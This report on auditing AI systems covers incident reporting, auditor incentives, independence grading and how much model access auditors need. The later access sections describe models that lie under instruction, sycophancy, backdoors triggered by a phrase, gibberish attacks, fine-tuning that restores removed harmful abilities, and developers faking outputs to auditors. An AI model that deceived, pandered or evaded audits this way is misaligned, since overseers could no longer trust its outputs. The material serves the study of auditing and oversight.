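Several governments have since made incident reporting compulsory, but they put the duty on companies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires a report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days of a death, and 15 days of other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

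These laws differ in whether they cover the harms that most concern Raji and colleagues. The EU definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover a discriminatory hiring tool. California's definition covers only catastrophic harm, certain deaths and injuries, and some cases where a model deceives its developer, so a program that unfairly rejected thousands of tenants would not qualify.

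A company may also fail to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues, who found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Members of the public can submit reports to databases such as the AI Incident Database, but little work has gone into helping people without technical knowledge do so.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. A report can also lead to an investigation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that each report identify the exact model and version, and that investigators might get secure access to the system itself if the incident is severe enough. This is close to a complaint that triggers an audit, but the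 investigators would start from one failure and might never examine the rest of the system.

### Asking a question that an auditor can answer

The next choice, after the target, is what the auditor should find out. Raji and colleagues suggest that instead of asking "Is there bias?", an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment rules in the Fair Housing Act, the American law against housing discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race.

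An auditor who asks only whether there is bias could compare who sees an advertisement, who clicks on it or how often the software makes mistakes about each group. These measures may give different results, and the question does not define how large a difference is too large. The housing question specifies which system to examine, which rule applies and whom the rule protects. The auditor could try to place an advertisement for a flat and exclude Black users from seeing it. If the platform accepts the advertisement, the auditor has evidence that a regulator or court can use.

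Broad laws do not provide this precision on their own. The Digital Services Act covers the "recommender systems" of very large platforms, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have covered "automated decision systems", but neither gave auditors much guidance on what performance to expect. No single auditor could examine an entire platform.

Raji and colleagues see the same weakness in environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, which covers topics from global warming to executive pay. Eccles and colleagues found in 2012 that companies' climate reports varied greatly despite guidance from the US financial regulator. Some companies disclosed nothing, some used stock phrases and others gave detailed emissions figures. With criteria this loose, a company can get a certificate without changing much. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had nevertheless praised ESG as a model for AI, and said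 that this kind of self-monitoring could work "even better than regulations".

However, an audit with a precise question can miss a lot. The advertising platform might stop advertisers from excluding anyone by race, while its own software still shows the flat mostly to white users because it predicts that they will click. An auditor who tested only the advertisers' options would pass the platform. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition software as "100% accurate" across demographic groups by a civil liberties organisation's method. Even if that was true, it did not address the legal complaints about how the company had obtained its photographs of faces.

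Raji and colleagues would let many outside groups audit a system, each with a precise question about the harm that concerns it most. Existing law is a good place to start, but auditors cannot draw every question from it because some harms are legal. This approach requires more auditors and more access than one broad audit, and companies would have to answer to people whose questions they did not choose.

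### The other recommendations

Raji and colleagues make several recommendations about the other four design choices:

- A regulator or accrediting body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay, because auditors in a field experiment were more accurate when the audited company did not pay them.
- An audit oversight board should set the rules on independence and monitor the auditors.
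- Vetted auditors should have access to AI systems, if necessary through an interface that protects the model.
- Auditors should receive training and accreditation under common standards, and these should be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.
- Professional standards should limit auditors' legal liability, with loss of credentials for serious violations such as selling a company's information to its competitors.
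- A register should contain every audit report, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted applicants.
- Auditors should repeat their assessments after a product's release.

Raji et al. acknowledge that their evidence is selective and comes mainly from the United States, and that they treat each design choice separately. The choices may depend on each other. Access, for example, may help only if the auditor is independent. A government that adopted only one recommendation might therefore see little improvement. Raji et al. leave open whether the reforms should come through legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation, and they do not want companies to give up internal audits.

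The survey is also limited because it describes how the 13 systems are arranged but does not measure how well they work. A common feature is not necessarily a good one. For example, most of the third-party systems let the auditee choose and pay the auditor, which is one of the things Raji and colleagues most want to change.

### The two proposals compared

Falco et al. and Raji et al. both want precise criteria, some supervision of auditors and a shared record of incidents. But Falco et al. rely on data from the machines, while Raji et al. rely on reports from people. A recorder can capture a car braking late even if nobody noticed. It would be less useful when software logs an unfair rejection as a normal decision, but a complaint could help in that case. A regulator would do well to collect both machine data and reports.

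| | Falco and colleagues | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make safety principles enforceable across many companies | Make outside scrutiny effective |
| Kind of harm | Physical, emotional and financial harm; social justice is outside the main focus | Mainly discrimination and other harm to affected groups |
| Trusted actors | Independent auditors and sector boards | A wide range of accredited outsiders, under an oversight board |
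| Secrecy | The auditor protects intellectual property; companies disclose known risks and anonymised incident data | Vetted auditors see confidential material; a register makes at least summaries of their reports available |
| Enforcement | Insurers, courts and government agencies, with incentives first | Regulators, investors and affected people act on the findings; the legal route is left open |

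## Who employs, chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors whom the client chooses and pays may play down problems to protect their next audit fee. Toffel (2017), in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, points out that they may also do so because they hope to sell the client other services. Auditors on the company's own staff have a similar reason, since they could lose a promotion or their job over a harsh report.

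### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in an AI company's product and can either report it or leave it out. If the auditor reports it, there is a probability q that the company will hire someone else next time, which would lose the auditor a future fee F. If the auditor leaves it out, there is a probability d that somebody will discover the omission, which would bring a penalty P, such as a fine or a lost licence. Leniency pays when:

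qF > dP

If an auditor has a 50% chance of losing a $500,000 fee by reporting a fault, an honest report costs it $250,000 on average. If hiding the fault carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $2 million penalty, hiding it costs $200,000 on average. The auditor is then $50,000 better off on average hiding the fault, even though the penalty is four times the fee.

A regulator could make an honest report more profitable for the auditor than a lenient one by raising the chance of discovery above 12.5 per cent or the penalty above $2.5 million. It could also remove the company's power over the auditor's income. If a central pool pays the auditor and the company has no say in who gets the next job, q is zero, so an honest report costs the auditor nothing, while a lenient one still costs $200,000. The pool has this effect only if somebody other than the company chooses the auditor, because a company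 that can replace the auditor can still take away the fee after an honest report.

With the figures above, the penalty means that even when q is zero, a company would have to offer the auditor a bribe of more than $200,000 to hide the fault. If nobody checked the auditor's work, a small bribe would be enough, and the auditor could also save money by skipping the tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

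The best evidence that auditors respond to such incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in their air and water.

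Gujarat already had rules against abuse. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

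The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The visits were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
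- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Among plants that stayed under the old system, auditors reported about 16 per cent of readings over the legal limit, but the repeat measurements found about 44 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

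Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. However, the changes did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of the plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

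The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 per cent reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit of an AI company would have less effect if nobody was prepared to act on it.

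Raji and colleagues base their case for central funding on this field experiment. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the rest because all the auditors in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

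Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Without an adequate fee, an assigned auditor could not afford to do the work, and without repeat checks, a plant could pay the auditor on the side. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Repeat checks would be harder to interpret in AI. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement, but two competent auditors might reasonably choose different tests for a chatbot, which would make it harder to prove that the first had been lenient.

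### Customers who can go elsewhere

Testers can lose customers by failing them, even when the government fixes the fee. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, but car owners choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

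A garage that loses a customer loses much more than the test fee, because most testers also service and repair cars. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee that cost its owner over $2,200 a year in service and repairs. The F in the calculation should therefore include all the business the auditor hopes to get from the client.

Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. This makes it more likely that competition caused the leniency, although the garages' locations were not randomly assigned. Competition increased leniency more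 at new garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones.

Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found another sign of manipulation. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison for the audit of a large company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

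These findings give reason to doubt that a large market of AI auditors will raise standards. More auditors would mean shorter waits and probably lower prices, but if companies choose their own auditors, the auditors might also compete by being lenient.

### Enron and the sale of other services

Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. According to Raji and colleagues, Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

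Consulting work gives the auditor a much stronger incentive to hide a fault. If an AI company that drops its auditor also cancels a $500,000 consulting contract, F doubles to $1 million. The average cost of an honest report rises to $500,000, and the gain from hiding the fault grows from $50,000 to $300,000.

Most of the research that Raji and colleagues review supports this concern. Causholli and colleagues found that financial auditors did worse audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them in future. Murphy and Sandino found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the client other services. Bedford and colleagues, however, studied the expert reports that companies commission when they are takeover targets, and found that opportunities to sell other services did not reduce the quality of the reports, though they might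 have lowered the fees.

The effect may also depend on the kind of firm. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The role of organizational scope and governance in strengthening private monitoring*, analysed millions of car emissions tests and found that some combinations of services and some forms of governance made testing firms stricter. They suggest reputation and internal supervision as reasons. A large firm with a valuable name, for example, might lose more from a scandal than a small one. But a valuable reputation is not enough, since Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms.

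### Long relationships and rotation

An auditor may also become lenient simply by getting to know the client. Short and colleagues, whom Raji and colleagues cite, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and found that inspectors were more lenient in places they had inspected before. Mandatory rotation limits this familiarity. It also leaves an auditor in the last permitted year with no future fees from that client to protect, though a reputation for leniency could attract other clients.

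The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to rotate the partner who leads their audit. Three former chairmen of the SEC spoke in favour of making companies rotate audit firms too, but Congress did not adopt this. Gipper and colleagues found relatively few benefits from rotating partners, but companies did correct their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice some errors their predecessors missed.

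Rotation also means losing what an auditor has learned about a company. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need a lot of time just to understand how data about housing advertisements moves through a large platform. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because the plants could also choose the next auditor. For a complex AI system, it may be better to keep the audit firm and rotate the person leading the audit, provided the company cannot dismiss the firm for a harsh report.

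### The HireVue and Pymetrics audits

A client can influence an audit without asking for a false result. HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled the scope and publicity of ORCAA's audit. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask in what they called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues argue that this compromised the auditors' independence.

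There are good arguments for working this way. The audits were voluntary, so either company could have refused a hostile auditor and gone unaudited. The client also knows its own software best and can point out where a test would be misleading or miss an important component. A contract can also give the auditor access to internal material without the legal threats that uninvited investigators sometimes face.

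Auditors can consult the company without giving it the last word. They could invite its suggestions, add their own questions, and publish a list of who proposed what. They could also let the company check a draft for trade secrets without letting it block the conclusions. Raji and colleagues do not show that either audit reached a false conclusion, and an auditor can report honestly on a question that suits the client. But readers cannot know what the auditor would have asked if the client had not been involved.

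Calling an auditor "independent" doesn't tell readers who chose or paid it. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act counted auditors as independent even though the platforms they audited would choose and pay them.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the calculation:

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main weakness |
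|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator or a lottery assigns the auditor | The client cannot replace a harsh auditor, so q falls to zero | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | The auditor may not know the system well |
| A central pool pays a set fee | The client cannot adjust or withhold the fee | Part of the Gujarat package; New York's fixed prices did not prevent leniency | Does little if the client still chooses |
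| Ban on selling other services | F is smaller | Most of the studies link such sales to leniency | The audit fee is still at stake |
| Cooling-off period | The auditor has to wait for a consulting contract or a job with the client | None of the studies described here tests it separately | A patient auditor can wait, and experts are scarce |
| Rotation | The auditor has fewer future fees to protect | Mixed | The new auditor has to learn the system |
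| Repeat checks | d is larger | Part of the Gujarat package | Someone else must be able to reproduce the result |

Assignment and pooled payment work best together, and repeat checks make both more effective. Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit is easier to introduce, because companies can keep their auditors. But a ban would not have changed the first example above, where the audit fee alone made leniency profitable. Cooling-off periods, such as ForHumanity's 12 months, have the same limitation.

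A regulator could fund a pool without public money by charging every company a levy and paying auditors from the proceeds, so that no company pays its own auditor. Gujarat has a simpler system. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state at random since March 2015, and the plants pay a fixed cost. The regulator's staff cannot influence the choice either, so they cannot assign work as a favour.

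India introduced random assignment of environmental auditors nationally in 2025. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* reports that the new rules also bar auditors from auditing organisations they have a financial stake in or have previously provided services to. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the auditor's report merely advisory, and that official inspections do not remove bias when the government owns the company. The regulator can use this power to correct lenient audits, but could also use it to suppress harsh ones.

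A weaker reform is to pay the auditor before the result is known. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. This prevents a company from withholding payment for a bad rating, but the company can still hire a different agency next time. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

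### Public or private auditors

Governments can also do the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems, most of them American. These systems covered civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors.

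Stein and colleagues describe a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Public bodies answer to the public and can get security clearances and legal powers of access, but they find it hard to expand or redirect their staff quickly. Private auditors who depend on the auditee are more flexible but have a reason to be lenient. Auditors appointed by a public body fall in between. They could be highly independent, but many currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

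Public bodies tended to be more involved in industries where accidents could do severe harm to others, the risks were uncertain, safety was expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, since one agency can cover a few companies more easily than many. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. A government short of staff could divide the work on AI the same way, letting AI companies or other private firms run some of the tests while its own experts judge the results.

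For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this.

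The comparison describes existing arrangements but does not measure how well they work. Stein and colleagues assume that effective systems are largely those whose auditors suit the industry's conditions. An industry's existing system could instead reflect lobbying or history. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what to consider than for proving that public auditors do better. A public agency can also have conflicts of interest, especially if its government is a major customer of the company it audits.

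### When AI tools do the auditing

An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still share its blind spots. Audit firms increasingly use AI agents to test controls and examine records, and an agent built on the same model as the system it audits may miss the same faults as that system. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) therefore propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: control of the auditor, the underlying technology (the "substrate"), and the evidence.

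| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
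| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secured hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 3 for party, but 0 overall if they used the auditee's own model for the checking. If a company does not disclose which technology it uses, the substrate grade cannot be higher than 1.

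Some simple mathematics shows why a shared model matters. Suppose the system and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The probability that both miss it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the system and its auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If their misses always coincide, 10 per cent do, and the auditor catches nothing the system missed. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding auditors. If the correlation between any two is ρ, n auditors are only as effective as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which about 5 per cent of faults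 would get past both the system and one auditor. Those judges were rating text, so the correlation may differ for audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled audits of an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. They calculated how often each audit would catch and report a fault the agent had missed, and compared the audits' rates on the type of fault each handled worst. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family scored 8.9 per cent, while an in-house team with different technology and tamper-proof records scored 51.6 per cent.

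Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values that produce these percentages, and they say that the sizes of the differences change with those values. The percentages therefore don't show that technology matters more than who pays. They assume, for example, that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 per cent of the faults it catches. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the plants reported only about 16 readings over the limit for every 44 that the engineers found. The 90 per cent figure looks optimistic by comparison, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because some of the Gujarat auditors probably never took the measurements.

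Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. In the model, those graded 1 scored anywhere from zero to 51.6 per cent, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. They also require a named person, with the authority to withhold approval, to sign the audit opinion. Audit firms may not be ready to assess their own tools in this way. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest British firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

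## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with no ties to a company can still miss a fault if the company shows too little of its system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that developers still decided how much access outsiders had to frontier models, and that outsiders could often only send questions and read the answers.

### What each level of access reveals

An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it panders to its user's opinions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might answer differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal.

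An auditor can start with the same access as any member of the public, asking the product about the same tax policy once as a conservative and once as a liberal. If the answers contradict each other, the auditor has evidence of a fault but cannot tell which part of the product caused it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with refusals. The model may have declined to answer, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the app may have cut the answer short.

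Many developers also offer an application programming interface (API), through which the auditor's own software can send thousands of paired questions. This lets the auditor estimate how often the chatbot panders on the topics tested, but not show that it never does, because nobody can try every question.

With grey-box access, the auditor might also see the model's probabilities for the next word. The chatbot might call the policy "sensible" to both users, but give that word a probability of 90 per cent for one and 51 per cent for the other. The answers look identical, but the probabilities show that the model leans towards one user. Probabilities also help the auditor search for failures, because they show whether a change of wording has brought the model closer to a bad answer. The auditor could also use logs to see how the chatbot treated real users. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-,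 and Black-Box Access* (2026) also counts a system's standing instructions as grey-box evidence.

An auditor with deeper access can examine the activations, the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. The auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from these numbers. If no probe can do it, that is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of matching answers. A successful probe is weaker evidence for sycophancy, since a model might encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers. Casper and colleagues caution that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

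An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output, which makes searching for failures much more efficient. They can also train the model further (fine-tuning). Developers train their models not to use harmful abilities, but researchers have restored such abilities by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Fine-tuning can therefore show an auditor what the model might do if somebody stole it or removed its safeguards. A developer can allow some fine-tuning without handing over the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as grey-box access.

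An auditor can use training data to find the cause of a fault. For instance, the people who rated the chatbot's practice answers may have preferred the flattering ones. An auditor may also need the data to judge whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully, or whether an outsider planted harmful material in the data. Researchers who searched widely used datasets have found hateful content and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

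Documents show what the company knew and how it reasoned. An auditor who has the company's test results also does not need to repeat the tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a survey about model use that had problems with its sample size and question wording.

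Finally, the auditor can question the staff. For a review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers from Anthropic, and interviewed key employees. In the sycophancy case, an auditor might learn from an interview that engineers reported the problem and a manager decided to launch anyway. Employees can misremember or protect their employer, so an auditor would want to check their accounts against documents.

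A company can grant these kinds of access in almost any combination. An auditor who could read every document but not test the model would depend on the company's description of it.

### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

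They argue that a black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and the inputs that cause some failures are nearly impossible to guess. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. Other models fail when given text that looks like gibberish. A human tester would probably never type such text, but software with access to the weights can search for it directly.

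The choice of questions can also mislead the auditor. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can correct those answers without fixing the cause. Asking the model to explain its answers does not solve the problem, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers. This mismatch matters where the law entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision.

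A black-box audit is also of limited help in fixing the model. The company can train the model on the examples it got wrong, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. With white-box access, an auditor can sometimes trace the fault to a particular component.

Some of the paper's evidence is more favourable to black-box testing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models, by working on an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones. These results show the power of white-box methods, but they also mean that an auditor can get some of the benefit without the company's permission. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that nobody has worked out how to analyse the inside of a large model thoroughly.

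Later experiments have had mixed results. In one, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. In another, white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. Testing gives concrete evidence about the system a company built, which may differ from the intended system described in its documents. The same test works on models of any design, and it exposes fewer secrets. They add that the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the same system the public uses and the company reports the system's answers honestly.

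Casper and colleagues want an auditor's access to increase with the level of scrutiny required, so they do not propose white-box access for every audit. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A weak audit can do harm by making people trust a system they would otherwise have examined more closely.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

If a company refuses to show the inside of its model, an auditor might be able to compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this works.

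The researchers chose three audit tasks to which they knew the right answers, and trained probes to carry them out. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could learn from, and the probe's size, as a proxy for computing power. They trained a probe for every combination and scored it on cases it had not seen, repeating each combination 64 times to account for chance.

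P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score for access level ℓ, n queries and a probe with p adjustable values, or parameters. Goyal and colleagues drew lines through the combinations with equal scores. If one line passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can trade access for queries, or queries for access, without doing a worse audit. If more queries never improve the score, they cannot make up for missing access.

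The access levels follow the structure of a neural network, which processes an input in a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The probes first used only the model's final answer, then the score or probabilities behind it, and then one hidden layer after another, working backwards from the output.

### Fairness depends mostly on the number of queries

In the first experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Some treated two groups of people alike and others treated them very differently. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average predictions for the two groups.

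More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These differences are substantial because the gap can only range from 0 to 1.

Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs already has the relevant information and mainly needs more of it. Basic statistics gives the same answer. If a classifier accepts half of each group and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is:

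1 ÷ √n

The estimate will typically be off by about ten percentage points with 100 queries and about two points with 2,500. An auditor of hiring software would therefore benefit from asking for a large sample of decisions before arguing about access to the model's weights.

### Checking whether the answers are genuine

The second experiment concerned a developer who responds to a query by reporting the model's answer to a different input. The probe was meant to distinguish these false answers from genuine ones. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this and made the false answers look plausible.

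They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Probes that saw only the classifier's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. A yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

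The layer nearest the input was probably useful because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations consistently than to change a final answer. Access to activations can therefore be worthwhile even in a fairness audit, to check that the reported outputs are real.

### Detecting lies in language models

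The third experiment used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from an existing dataset in which the models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

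Access mattered most here too, though nearly all of the benefit came from a single hidden layer, the first one back from the output. That layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer by 0.01 or less. The average scores, with and without it, were:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

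An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, so a company that refuses internal access could partly compensate by providing much more data. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model, which was also the only one where more data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

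The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In one kind, a model falsely claimed not to know something when a user had stated a harmful intention. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. In tests where a model under similar pressure chose a different answer than usual, probes for two of the models did no better than chance.

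More data often made the probes worse at detecting new lies, and more access sometimes did too. As the data grew, scores on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while scores on familiar lies kept rising. The probes had presumably learned to recognise features specific to the training examples, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

### From the laboratory to a real audit

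Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in controlled conditions. They trained the fairness probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true fairness gaps they had already measured, and the reported number of queries does not include this preparation. A real auditor has one system to examine and does not know its true gap in advance.

The classifiers were also tiny. Each took five numbers as input and had 865 parameters, while the auditor's largest probes had about 200,000, over 200 times as many. A frontier model would be much larger than the probes, and the auditor would have to choose which of its vast number of activations to examine.

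Computing power probably matters less in real fairness audits than it did in the experiment, because the probes had to learn from examples how to calculate the difference between two averages, which an auditor can do with a pocket calculator.

Some of the scores are likely too high because the contour plots use the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor would not know which run was best. Others may be too low because a different method might work better than the probes. For instance, the probe that scored no better than chance from predictions alone was tested on an unfamiliar classifier. An auditor who could query the same system independently, perhaps as an ordinary customer, might notice that its answers differed from those the company reported.

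The result on new lies is more worrying for auditors, who will rarely have examples of the exact kind of deception a system might use. The experiment on large language models produced a clear failure, and one is enough to show that success on one kind of lie does not guarantee success on another.

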